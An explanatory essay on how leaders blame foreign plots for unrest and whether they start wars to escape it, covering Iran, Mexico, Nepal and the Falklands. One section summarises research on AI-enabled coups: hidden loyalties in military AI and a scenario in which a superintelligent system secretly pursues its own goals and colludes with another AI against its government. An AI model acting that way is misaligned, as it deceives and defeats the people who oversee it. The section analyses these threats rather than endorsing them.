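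The audience for online propaganda was also limited. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study that identified 56,505 Malian Twitter accounts in a country of more than 20 million people. They also cite a survey of 38 African countries in which radio was the most used source of news. AI text can reach radio listeners too. According to YAC News, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had used an AI model to write pro-Russian stories for a daily radio broadcast.

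On this evidence, Russian-linked networks mostly exploited the coups and helped the new rulers stay popular. They may have made the coups somewhat more likely, but nobody has measured that effect.

### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal's revolt was also partly organised online, by real people. On 4 September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children who showed off their wealth online. On 8 September they marched on parliament in Kathmandu, and police killed at least 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but the killings had made the crowds larger and angrier. The next day protesters burned the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

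The 3.5% rule would have required about a million protesters in a country of roughly 30 million, and no credible report put the turnout close to that. Oli fell because his support collapsed. Ministers resigned, and the army chief reportedly advised him to step down. Soldiers took control of the streets only after he left office.

Protesters used Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, to share information and then discuss who should govern. A server run by the youth group Hami Nepal grew to more than 100,000 members. In an online poll, about half of 7,713 votes went to Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. On 12 September, Karki became interim prime minister after talks between the president, the army and representatives of the protesters.

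Like PRISONBREAK, the Nepali organisers used social media to call for action against a government. But they had friends and classmates who could vouch for them, they could meet the army chief in person, and they were responding to deaths that everyone knew were real.

Fake accounts could have mattered most in the poll. Discord didn't check who was Nepali, or whether each member was a different person. A few thousand fake accounts could have changed the result of a vote with 7,713 participants, though they would have been far too few to fill the streets of Kathmandu. The president and the army would still have had to accept the winner, and Karki was a well-known public figure whom they could assess for themselves. A movement without leaders is more exposed to such interference once it has won, because it then has to decide quickly who speaks for it.

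### When AI replaces the soldiers

In every case above, people with weapons had to change sides, stand aside or seize power for themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought warn that advanced AI could make the consent of such people unnecessary. They argue that rulers and plotters have always needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might take power without them.

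Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could build military and government AI systems loyal only to them and use these to stay in office illegally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which would remain when an army later adopted them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. A plot might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

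Persuasion has only a supporting role in this argument. Its main assumptions go well beyond a bot network:

- AI systems can match or exceed skilled people in many kinds of military and political work.
- Armed forces have given such systems control of enough weapons to defeat, or at least deter, the human units that remain.
- One person or a small group can direct the systems without effective checks.
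- Any hidden loyalty survives the tests that an army or a government would run before using them.

The Chinese coup in *AI 2027* depends on even stronger assumptions. China and the United States must both have superintelligent systems, and the Chinese one must secretly pursue its own goals and betray its government through a deal with its American counterpart. It must also control enough of the state, and enough drones, to have the same effect as a mutiny by the whole security apparatus, without any soldier having to decide to disobey. This last assumption removes the obstacle that defeated the protesters in Bahrain.

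The scenarios are still possible, and governments are likely to give AI more military work. But a network of 10,000 convincing personas wouldn't help an outsider take control of military drones. Heads of state, military officials and executives of AI companies are best placed to carry out the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, because they already have access to the systems. A fake uprising might give one of them an excuse to declare an emergency, but seizing power would depend on the machines they already controlled.

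## Why do leaders blame unrest on foreign enemies?

Blaming unrest on a foreign enemy lets a leader treat a dispute with citizens as a matter of national defence. The government can then pursue protesters as agents of a hostile state instead of answering their complaints about, for example, prices. Both elected presidents and dictators make this accusation, and it is hard to rebut when it is partly true.

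### What a leader gains

Soldiers and police who would not fire on their neighbours might fire on foreign agents, so the accusation can help a leader use force, though it doesn't always work. In October 2019, after protests over metro fares in Santiago, Chile's president, Sebastián Piñera, sent soldiers onto the streets and declared that the country was "at war against a powerful enemy", an apparent reference to Venezuela. The next day, the general in charge of security in the capital said that he was not at war with anyone.

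Governments can also write the accusation into law, so that it outlasts the protests. Seven months after Russia's protests of December 2011, parliament required organisations that received foreign money and took part in politics to register as "foreign agents". Chinese officials blamed the United States for the Hong Kong protests of 2019. A year later, a new national security law made "collusion" with foreign forces, which includes asking a foreign government for sanctions, punishable by life in prison.

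A shared enemy may also keep a ruler's allies together. In *Paranoia with a Purpose* (2016), a study of Kyrgyzstan, the political scientist Scott Radnitz argues that politicians can build coalitions around a conspiracy theory. A minister who has publicly called the protesters traitors will also find it harder to join them later.

For *Revealing Schemes* (2021), Radnitz collected more than 1,500 conspiracy claims from across the former Soviet Union. Officials made these claims more often when they faced serious political competition or a destabilising event than when they ruled unchallenged. Radnitz argues that leaders announce plots to look informed and in command when events suggest otherwise. Governments can keep announcing plots after the danger has passed, and may weaken themselves by doing so.

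The accusation has other drawbacks. It implies that the security services failed to notice foreign agents organising a revolt. The protesters know whether anyone paid them, and their families probably do too. A leader who believes the accusation may spend weeks looking for whoever paid the protesters while the original grievance gets worse.

### The "colour revolution" charge

Russian officials often call the supposed plot a "colour revolution". The name comes from the protest movements that removed governments in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, and many people count Serbia's revolt of 2000 among them. Western governments helped some of these movements. Otpor, the Serbian youth movement that opposed Slobodan Milošević, received Western money and training, and his government put up posters of Otpor activists with dollars stuffed into their pockets. Milošević fell anyway,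 after Serbs had lived through a decade of wars and sanctions under him and he had just refused to accept an election defeat.

In December 2011 Vladimir Putin, then Russia's prime minister, said that Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, had given opposition activists "a signal" by criticising the parliamentary elections. A week later he suggested that someone had paid students to attend the protests, and joked that he had mistaken the protesters' white ribbons for condoms. People brought condoms to the next big rally in Moscow, where the police counted 29,000 people, up from 25,000 at the previous one. The organisers claimed far more. Turnout might have risen anyway, but Putin's remarks evidently didn't keep people at home.

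In November 2024 the canopy of a railway station in Novi Sad, Serbia, collapsed, killing 16 people, and students who blamed corruption began months of protests. President Aleksandar Vučić, who had been Milošević's information minister, called the movement an attempted colour revolution. The students wanted to know why the canopy had fallen, and foreign funding for their protests, even if it existed, would not have explained that.

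### Iran's leaders in January 2026

Iran's leaders blamed foreign enemies before, during and after the crackdown in which security forces killed thousands of protesters. On 5 January the state-controlled Fars News Agency, citing the armed forces' chief of staff, accused the United States and Israel of using "soft warfare" to create insecurity, according to Iran International's *How Tehran whitewashes its crimes abroad*. On 9 January, during the killings, Ali Khamenei accused protesters of working for Donald Trump.

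In a speech on 17 January, Khamenei said of the unrest, "This was an American conspiracy" (Hubenko, 2026, in DW's live blog *Iran*). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S.-based activist agency says it has verified 3,919 deaths* reports that he also called the protesters "foot soldiers" of the United States. He acknowledged for the first time in the same speech that several thousand people had died, and blaming Trump allowed him to do so without accepting responsibility.

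The next day President Masoud Pezeshkian made a similar argument about the economy, blaming any hardship Iranians faced on American enmity and "inhumane sanctions". This was only partly true, because it left out the government's own mismanagement.

*Axis of amplification* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) examined nearly 800 English-language posts made by accounts linked to the Iranian state between 28 December and 17 January. The accounts used the word "riots" about six times as often as "protests". They largely ignored the unrest in English until 8 January, the day the authorities cut off the internet. The institute suggests that officials at first hoped to avoid foreign attention.

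Iran's allies mostly repeated the accusation, but doing so did not commit them to much. The Houthis in Yemen said the United States and Israel directed the protests. A news outlet affiliated with Hezbollah in Lebanon conceded that the protests had an economic cause, but blamed sanctions for it and foreign agents for the later violence. Hezbollah's leader said only that the group would decide about intervening "in due course". Hamas published little or nothing official about the protests. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations cited them as an example of "colour revolution methods". Chinese state media coverage was mostly factual and presented China as a force for peace.

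### How real posts became proof of a plot

Iranian officials drew some of their evidence from genuine posts. The Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), a group at Rutgers University, tracked the government's claims across more than 300 accounts on X. The Free Press's account of the findings, carried by Iran International, describes how two such posts became part of the government's case.

On 29 December, the day after the protests began, a Persian-language account associated with the Mossad urged Iranians to go out onto the streets and told them, "We are also with you on the ground." JNS's *Fact vs fiction* calls this the Mossad's official account, while The Free Press describes it as affiliated. On 2 January Mike Pompeo, a former CIA director and secretary of state, posted a message of support with a joke implying that Mossad agents were among the protesters. Screenshots of both posts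 spread through Persian-language channels, presented as proof of foreign infiltration. On 10 January Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, attached Pompeo's post to a post mocking the US government for calling Iran's suspicions delusional.

The posts show that Israel and a prominent American wanted credit for the protests, or at least wanted to worry Tehran, but they are poor evidence that either country started the protests. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel organised the protests, and a 60% chance that a Mossad account would post such a message if it did. A hostile agency would enjoy frightening Iran's government anyway, so the reader puts the chance of the same post at 50% if Israel was not involved. Seeing the post should then raise the reader's estimate from 10% to only about 12%.

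Another reader thinks there is only a 10% chance that an agency would boast about protests it hadn't organised. The same post raises this reader's estimate to 40%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a true detail is so useful to a government. Readers will give it far too much weight if they don't ask how likely it would be without a plot.

Iran's government could point to other true or plausible details when it blamed foreign enemies. Its Foreign Ministry cited the "Iran Mission Center" that the CIA set up in 2017 and quoted Turkey's foreign minister as saying the Mossad's role in the protests was obvious. Middle East Eye's *Strange figures and unexplained killings* argues that eyewitness accounts and the Mossad's record in Iran suggest some outside influence on the ground. Al Jazeera's *Network linked to Israel pushes to shape external Iran protest narrative* (2026) describes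 a coordinated hashtag campaign involving Israeli officials and suspicious accounts. PRISONBREAK, the network of fake Iranian accounts on X, had been calling for revolution for months.

All of this could be true and the general claim could still be false. If 500 foreign agents had joined a crowd of five million, they would have been one in 10,000. Even if the government had arrested them all, nearly five million Iranians with complaints of their own would have remained.

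NCRI found that most of the online engagement with the accusation came from independent influencers rather than Iranian state media. The American far-right commentator Nick Fuentes called the unrest "totally astroturfed by Israel and the US". NCRI suspects that two large accounts central to spreading the claim were fronts for a foreign government, possibly Russia's. But people who repeated the claim may simply have believed it, and critics of Iran's government can wrongly treat them all as foreign agents, as Tehran does with protesters.

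### Mexico's "Generation Z" march

On 1 November 2025 a teenage cartel recruit killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan and a critic of the Mexican government's approach to organised crime. Accounts using the name Generation Z were already promoting a national march for 15 November. Two days before the march, President Claudia Sheinbaum gave part of her daily press conference to Miguel Ángel Elorza of Infodemia, the government's service for countering false information. Elorza called it "a digital political operation" that people in Mexico and abroad had financed and coordinated.

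Mexico Solidarity's *Behind the “Gen Z” March* (2025) reproduces Infodemia's evidence in English. It lists 179 TikTok accounts and 359 Facebook communities that promoted the march in step. At least 50 of the TikTok accounts were new, and 28 Facebook pages had administrators outside Mexico. In late October the accounts were demanding a vote to remove Sheinbaum. After Manzo's murder, they all began to say the march was in his memory. Infodemia also said the promoters included opposition politicians and the billionaire Ricardo Salinas Pliego, who was in a tax dispute with the state. It put the cost of the campaign at 90 million pesos, about $4.9 million.

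The evidence is stronger for coordination than for a foreign plot. Even if all 28 foreign-run pages were among the 359 Facebook communities, they would make up only 8% of them, and some of their administrators may be Mexicans living abroad. The sudden change of message is also less suspicious than it looks, because the murder shocked the country and genuine critics of the government changed the subject too. The estimated cost of 90 million pesos comes to about 167,000 for each of the 538 accounts and communities, so either most of the money was spent on something else or the estimate is too high.

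Later evidence pointed to people inside Mexico. Mexico News Daily (2025) reports that the head of Sheinbaum's party published a contract under which the opposition National Action Party was paying one of the march's main promoters 2.1 million pesos. Revista de la Universidad de México's *El activismo creativo de la juventud mexicana* (2026) reports that journalists traced a significant part of the online campaign, including bots and anonymous accounts, to an operation coordinated by opposition politicians. Some young activists distrusted the march for the same reason, and the administrator of the original Generation Z server on Discord had denied any connection with the march.

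Thousands of people nevertheless marched in Mexico City, and others marched in 30 states. Courthouse News' *Mexican president slams opposition demonstrations* (2025) reports that ten mayors had been murdered in Sheinbaum's first 13 months in office. Sheinbaum replied that most of the marchers were not young. An Associated Press report, published as Los Angeles Times' *Marcha inspirada por la Generación Z suma a más críticos del gobierno* (2025), also described more government critics than young people. The name "Generation Z" was therefore misleading, but older people who fear the cartels are still real protesters. One young marcher interviewed for El País' *Una multitud secunda la manifestación de la Generación Z en México* (2025) said nobody had been paid to come.

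Critics also objected to the government's response. The newspaper columnist Castillo (2025) wrote that its first impulse had been to discredit young people who were asking it to listen, though she accepted that it would be naive to ignore the political interests involved. EU SEE's *Protests and tensions surrounding the ‘Generation Z’ movement*, an alert about conditions for civil society, raised the concern that the government had exposed personal data by showing, at a televised press conference, the accounts of people calling for the march. Criminals kill mayors in the country, so this exposure could endanger people whether or not a party was paying them.

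### Chinese accounts and American data centres

In August 2026, X announced that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI data centres. X didn't say how many people had seen the posts, what the rest of the accounts were doing, or who ran them, which made their importance hard to judge. DiResta reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience.

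It would not be unusual for a foreign campaign to attract little attention. DiResta recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections and published 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign*, published in June 2026, described what may have been part of the same Chinese operation. According to OpenAI, the operators used ChatGPT to make comic strips about electricity prices and posted them with links to real news stories. They also wrote long reports on how to build credible personas. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

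Many Americans needed no foreign encouragement to oppose data centres. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March. That increase is equivalent to about 32 million American adults, so each of the 200 accounts would have had to change about 160,000 minds to cause all of it. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, as saying that the debate "existed already".

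The Chinese accounts were still useful to supporters of data centres. In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on alleged foreign propaganda against data centres. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone, but the estimate doesn't measure China's part in the opposition. After X's announcement, the headline of Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* made it sound as if the whole network had worked on AI and energy. DiResta compares this with the mistake some on the American left made after 2016 of dismissing real opponents as Russian bots.

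X was right to look for the accounts, and a campaign that fails today may succeed later. But the finding is irrelevant to whether a data centre will raise a town's electricity bills, and local officials still have to work that out.

### Does the accusation reduce support for protesters?

Experiments suggest that people think less of protesters who have foreign help, at least when the evidence comes from a source they trust. Chow and Levin (2025) in *Muddying the Waters* surveyed 2,563 Americans and 2,664 Canadians about an imaginary protest against an oil pipeline. Some participants read that no foreign country had interfered. Others read that their own country's intelligence agencies were either 75% or 100% certain that Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway had given the protesters money or training.

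Learning of foreign help raised the share who wanted the police to arrest and restrain the protesters by about 8 percentage points in the United States and 11 in Canada. The share who wanted the government to give in to the protesters' demands fell by about 6 points in both countries. Participants doubted the protesters' commitment to their stated cause and suspected them of being part of a foreign plot. Support fell most among strong nationalists and among people who cared most about the environment, who would otherwise have been the protesters' natural allies. The effect did not clearly depend on which country had helped, whether it had sent money or trainers, or whether the help came before or after the protests began.

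These figures probably overstate what a leader facing unrest can achieve. The participants had to accept the intelligence agencies' findings as part of the story, but real citizens can decide that the president is lying. In 2019, for example, Joke Schauvliege, a Belgian regional minister, said that state security had told her who was really behind the country's school climate protests. The agency denied it, and she resigned.

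Open support from abroad may harm protesters less than secret help does. In *Diplomatic Support for Protest Movements*, Asadzade (2022) ran an experiment with 528 educated and politically active Iranians, recruited through personal contacts. All read about an imaginary protest in several cities. In some versions the United States spoke in support of the protesters or imposed sanctions on the government, and in some the protest's leaders had also asked for foreign pressure. American support alone did not change participants' attitudes. Sympathy for the protesters fell only when their leaders had asked for foreign pressure, and it fell most among people who wanted to reform the system rather than keep or overthrow it.

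Asadzade argues that the request makes the government's usual claim of collusion believable. Reza Pahlavi made such a request in January 2026, when he called on other countries to act in support of the demonstrators, and Trump told the demonstrators that "help is on the way". The merchants who started the protests had not asked for either, but a government can easily present one exile's appeal as coming from all the protesters.

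Blaming foreign enemies may also win leaders support. The Turkish government blamed the 2016 coup attempt on the Gülen movement. In a survey experiment in Turkey soon after the attempt, reading conspiratorial claims about the movement and the United States made participants more likely to say they trusted President Erdoğan. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics, but it also appeared among opposition supporters. Because the coup attempt was real, people had good reason to feel threatened.

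The accusation might even deter people who don't believe it from protesting. In another experiment, Chinese internet users thought propaganda influenced other citizens more than it influenced them. Someone who doesn't believe in a foreign plot may still assume that their neighbours do and will stay at home, which makes protesting seem more dangerous.

None of these experiments found that accusing protesters of getting secret foreign help won them new supporters. Such a backfire seems most likely where the government already has little credibility, or where the protests are so large that nearly everyone knows somebody who went.

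### The liar's dividend

Besides blaming foreigners for real events, a leader can deny that the events happened. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials on more than 15,000 American adults in five survey experiments. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, then invented responses in which the politician falsely called the report fake. In some responses, the politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true. In others, the politician attacked opponents and asked supporters for their backing.

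Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. The denials worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

If the same is true of a crackdown, a government that wants to deny it has a reason to stop people from sharing video. Iran's shutdown prevented much of this sharing, although some footage of snipers and body bags still got out. Reports of the death toll therefore relied heavily on written counts by human rights groups. ISD found the government's supporters abroad dismissing those groups as fronts for the United States or Israel. The Russian state broadcaster RT suggested that Israel had fabricated evidence of abuses.

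Video may also be losing its advantage as AI fakes improve. Several news organisations published PRISONBREAK's false footage of the strike on Evin Prison, which gave Iran's government an example to cite when casting doubt on real recordings. After the march in Mexico City, AI-generated videos circulated of parents demanding justice for detentions that had never happened. Police did detain 20 people that day, and their parents would find it harder to get people to believe a real video.

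## Do leaders start conflicts abroad to escape unrest at home?

There is surprisingly weak evidence that leaders start conflicts abroad to relieve political trouble at home, although some may have done so and the idea, known as diversionary conflict, is old and plausible. In one of the broadest tests, leaders in danger of losing office were less likely than secure leaders to start an international crisis. Leaders can risk much less by blaming a foreign enemy for unrest than by fighting one. A fake uprising could still lead to war, because governments can also fight by mistake, in revenge, or because a rival looks weak.

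### Why a conflict might help a leader

The sociologist Georg Simmel argued that conflict with outsiders pulls a group together, and that war is sometimes a divided state's last chance to overcome its divisions but can also break it up for good. Levy (1989), in *Domestic Politics and War*, explains that the sociologist Lewis Coser later set two conditions. The group must already have some cohesion, and its members must think that the threat endangers all of them. Otherwise an outside conflict divides them further. Levy complains that researchers often cite Coser without mentioning these conditions. A country in revolt may well fail to meet them, because people who see their president as the main danger have little reason to unite behind the president against a neighbour.

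The rally effect is a short-lived rise in a leader's support during an international crisis. The political scientist John Mueller described it in the early 1970s, after studying how American presidents' approval ratings changed following sudden, dramatic events abroad. In Gallup's polls, George W. Bush's approval rose from 51% to 90% within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. His father had 89% approval at the end of the Gulf War in early 1991, but lost the 1992 election. Neither president had started the dispute, and people may be less forgiving of a leader who seems to have started one.

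Vladimir Putin's approval rose from 69% in February 2014 to 80% in March, when Russia annexed Crimea, according to the Levada Centre, a Russian pollster. Some respondents may have hidden their real views. Tobias Theiler uses Crimea to study two separate steps, according to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for research on international relations. A conflict may strengthen people's attachment to their nation, and that attachment may then become support for the leader. The second step can fail, since a person can feel more patriotic and still want a new president.

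A leader who expects no rally may have another reason to fight. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) argue that voters can't easily tell whether a foreign intervention is wise because leaders know much more about it than they do. Voters therefore tend to judge a war by its result and remove leaders who fail. The threat of removal should discourage reckless wars, but it has little effect on a leader who is about to lose office anyway.

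### The leader's gamble

Suppose a leader has a 0.2 chance of keeping office if nothing changes. If the leader starts a conflict, the chance of winning it is 0.4. A leader who wins keeps office with probability 0.9, and one who loses is always removed. Starting the conflict therefore raises the leader's chance of keeping office from 0.2 to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. For a leader who already has a 0.6 chance of keeping office, the same conflict would lower it to 0.36.

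The endangered leader gains from a conflict if the chance of victory is above 22% (0.2 ÷ 0.9), while the safer leader gains only if it is above 67%. Under either leader, the country loses the war 60% of the time. The leader's interests differ most from the country's when the leader is about to fall.

Losing office can also mean exile, prison or death. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argued that leaders care about how they lose office as well as whether they lose it. The example can include this if keeping office is worth 1, a quiet retirement 0, and exile or death −0.5.

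| What happens to a leader who falls | Does nothing, 0.2 chance of keeping office | Does nothing, 0.6 chance of keeping office | Starts the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet retirement in every case | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Exile or death, but only after defeat in war | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Exile or death in every case | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

If a leader faces exile or death only after losing a war, starting one is no longer worthwhile, even for the endangered leader. Any punishment with a payoff below about −0.27 is enough to deter it. But a leader who expects the protesters to execute them gains no safety by staying at peace, so war is again worth the risk. Protesters can therefore make war less attractive by credibly offering the ruler a safe retirement.

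*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that a gamble can help a leader even if, on average, it gains the country nothing. Suppose 201 people decide independently whether a leader stays, and each is more likely to support the leader when the country does well. If each has a 45% chance of supporting the leader, the leader has only about an 8% chance of winning a majority. A risky plan is equally likely to raise each person's chance of support to 55% or cut it to 35%. The average is still 45%, but the leader's chance of survival rises to about 46%, because the leader had little to lose. If each person instead starts with a 55% chance of supporting the leader, a gamble of the same size cuts the leader's chance of survival from 92% to about 54%.

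Their historical example is Germany's decision in early 1917 to let its submarines attack merchant ships without restriction. German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the First World War, but they were desperate for a peace good enough to satisfy people at home. The United States declared war in April, and in November 1918 the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands. Germany was already at war, though, so the case is better evidence that leaders will take large risks to satisfy people at home than that they start wars to escape unrest.

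### Argentina and the Falklands

The most famous supposed diversionary war began on 2 April 1982, when Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina calls the Malvinas. Argentina's economy had collapsed the year before. On 30 March the government had put down a large demonstration in Buenos Aires, and within days crowds were cheering the president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, for taking the islands. That support ended when Argentina surrendered on 14 June, after 649 Argentines and 255 British servicemen had died. Galtieri's fellow generals removed him that week, and an elected government took over in 1983.

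Oakes (2006) gives a more careful version of the diversionary reading in *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, arguing that leaders facing unrest turn to diversion when they can't reform or use repression. An almost bankrupt government, for example, can't easily buy off its critics.

In *The Limits of Diversion*, Fravel (2010) chose to study the Falklands War and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because they should be easy cases for diversion theory. If the theory can't explain these, it is unlikely to explain many others. Fravel found little support for it in either case. Turkey had another motive, since a coup backed by Greece's military rulers had overthrown the president of Cyprus five days before Turkish troops landed.

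An Argentine government inquiry produced the most detailed evidence against the view that Argentina invaded the Falklands to distract from unrest at home. The inquiry questioned the war's planners under oath in 1982 and 1983, and the government declassified their testimony in 2012. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) uses that testimony to argue against that view.

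The timing of Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falklands (Malvinas) fits badly with the idea that its leaders were trying to escape unrest at home. According to *The Year of the Malvinas*, on 15 December 1981 Admiral Jorge Anaya, the head of the navy, secretly ordered a plan to take the islands. The junta, the three commanders who ruled the country, made its formal decision on 5 January. Schenoni and colleagues estimate that conditions at home deteriorated about two months later. The junta had intended to invade on 15 May, but brought the date forward after a dispute over Argentine scrap-metal workers on South Georgia, another British island, made it likely that Britain would send more ships.

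The military had also been aggressive when it was popular. In December 1978, a few months after Argentina won the football World Cup, the junta sent the fleet to seize islands held by Chile. A storm delayed the operation, and the Pope's mediation ended the crisis. The navy had also proposed taking the Falklands that year, but the other two members of the junta voted against it.

The junta also did not prepare a propaganda campaign. The economy minister learned of the invasion on the morning it happened. The interior minister found out a few hours earlier, when he went to see Galtieri about the trade unions and Galtieri asked why he had to bring up the problem that day of all days.

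This testimony has weaknesses, because the officers had just lost a war and admitting that they had sent conscripts to die for popularity would have ruined them. The lack of a publicity plan may only reflect secrecy. The regime's difficulties also began before March, with the economic collapse of 1981. The dates rule out the popular story that the junta invaded because of the demonstration on 30 March, but the junta may still have hoped to rescue a failing regime.

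Domestic politics may also have contributed through bargaining within the government. Schenoni and colleagues cite historians who think Galtieri agreed to the invasion in return for the navy's support for his presidency. In that case, he was trying to satisfy the navy's commander rather than distract the public. Levy describes similar bargaining in revolutionary France, where nearly all the main factions wanted war in 1792 for different reasons. Before Russia's war with Japan in 1904, one faction promoted expansion in Korea to weaken the finance minister, Sergei Witte. According to Witte, Russia's interior minister said at the time that the country needed "a short victorious war" to hold back revolution. The two men were rivals, so the quote may not be genuine. Russia lost the war and had a revolution in 1905.

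In *The Origins of the South Atlantic War*, Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen (2001) also reject the idea that the junta went to war to distract from unrest at home, arguing that Argentine society was too passive to threaten it. They argue instead that Argentina was catching up with Britain militarily. But Britain had announced naval cuts for later in 1982, so a junta that cared only about winning should have waited. The dispute over South Georgia better explains why it hurried. Overall, the evidence suggests that the junta acted on an old territorial claim and a bargain inside the regime, with popularity as an added benefit.

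### Evidence from many countries

Individual cases can mislead because historians have studied wars much more than unrest that led to no war. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) uses data on 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. The average leader had about a 1% chance of starting an international crisis in any year. Leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start one as those with a high risk. The study also found no sign of a rally effect, since leaders became more likely to lose office as the risk of a crisis rose.

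The risk of losing office and the risk of a crisis can each affect the other. To separate the two effects, Chiozza and Goemans used factors that they assumed influenced only one of the risks. For example, they assumed that a leader's age affects the chance of losing office but not the chance of starting a crisis. That assumption is questionable because Horowitz, McDermott and Stam found in 2005 that older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes.

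Insecure leaders mostly avoided conflict, even though it seemed likely to help them stay in office. Winning or drawing a conflict cut a leader's risk of losing office by 44% to 50%, and defeat did not raise it overall. The risk of exile or death may partly explain why they avoided it, because the study recorded whether leaders lost office but not what happened to them afterwards.

Other studies support diversion under narrower conditions. *Territorial Diversion* (Tir, 2010) argued that an embattled leader would do best to pick a fight over land, because people feel strongly about it, and found support for this. The Falklands fit that description. *When Is Domestic Political Unrest Related to International Conflict?* (Nicholls, Huth and Appel, 2010) examined Japan's military threats, concessions in negotiations and escalation of confrontations from 1890 to 1941, and found strong support for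 a link between unrest and conflict under certain conditions.

Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?* summarises a 2017 study by Kyle Haynes of which countries leaders confront when they face unrest at home. A leader seeking a rally would presumably pick a traditional enemy, while one trying to prove their competence would pick an impressive opponent. Haynes found that conflicts begun during unrest were more likely to target stronger states, with no sign of a preference for traditional enemies or nearby countries. This fits the gamble explanation better than the rally explanation, but it is harder to reconcile with Tir's result, because most disputes over land are between neighbours.

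Domestic trouble can also make leaders more accommodating abroad, since a government fighting a rebellion has good reason to avoid disputes with its neighbors. Fravel counts settlements in 17 of China's 23 territorial disputes, often with substantial compromises, and argues that China's leaders compromised most when they faced rebellions or doubts about their legitimacy. For example, China settled its border with Burma in 1960, the year after a revolt in Tibet.

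### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from poor data. Levy points out that many early studies covered only 1955 to 1960, an unusually peaceful period. Many also checked only whether unrest and foreign conflict occurred together. That correlation doesn't show that leaders start conflicts to escape unrest, because a war can also cause unrest by raising taxes, and unrest can tempt a neighbour to attack.

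Averages can also hide the behavior of a few desperate leaders. Suppose secure leaders have a 1.5% chance of starting a crisis each year. Of every 100 insecure leaders, 95 have a 0.5% chance, and the other five, who are almost certain to lose power, have a 5% chance. The average for insecure leaders is then about 0.7%, roughly half that of secure leaders. Comparing the two groups would suggest that insecurity makes leaders more peaceful, even though the five most desperate leaders are more than three times as likely as secure leaders to start a crisis.

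Other countries may avoid disputes with a president who seems to need an enemy. A neighbour might cancel a military exercise or postpone a claim to a disputed island. The president then has no convenient quarrel to escalate, and the year appears in the data as peaceful. In *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, Chiozza and Goemans (2004) criticise most earlier studies for leaving out this strategic behaviour. They also object that most studies used countries as the unit of analysis, although the theory is about leaders. When a new president takes office partway through a year, the country's record for that year can combine the choices of both presidents.

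If rivals often avoid confrontation with leaders who face unrest at home, leaders will have a motive for diversionary war more often than they start one. A low rate of war would then depend partly on neighbours being able to tell when a leader is in trouble.

### Cheaper responses

A leader facing unrest can usually choose repression, which keeps the army at home and doesn't require beating another state. Repression is still risky once the police have lost control. In Croissant and colleagues' study, most leaders whose armies used large-scale force fell within a year. Schenoni and colleagues note that Argentina's junta had successfully repressed the demonstration of 30 March, so it may have had alternatives to war.

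Concessions can work even after a leader has used the language of war. President Piñera of Chile had done so, but in November 2019 his government and most opposition parties agreed to hold a referendum on a new constitution, and he served out his term. Concessions hurt a ruler more if they look like weakness and encourage further demands. They also do little for a ruler if the protesters' main demand is that the ruler leave.

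Leaders can get some of the benefits of an outside enemy, with less danger, by making threats without going to war. During mass protests in Belarus in August 2020, President Alexander Lukashenko put troops on alert near the western border and accused NATO of planning to take the region. NATO denied it, and no fighting followed. Police continued to arrest protesters. Lukashenko kept power mainly because the security forces stayed loyal, so the alert may have made little difference.

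Threats can also become dangerous because repeated threats that lead to nothing may persuade the other side that the next one is also a bluff. Argentina had been threatening the British for years before 1982, and in February 1976 one of its destroyers fired across the bow of a British research ship.

Some leaders may look for an enemy inside the country, such as an ethnic or religious minority. *Domestic diversion and strategic behavior by minority groups* calls the evidence for this mixed. One possible reason is that minorities, like foreign rivals, avoid giving a troubled leader an excuse to target them.

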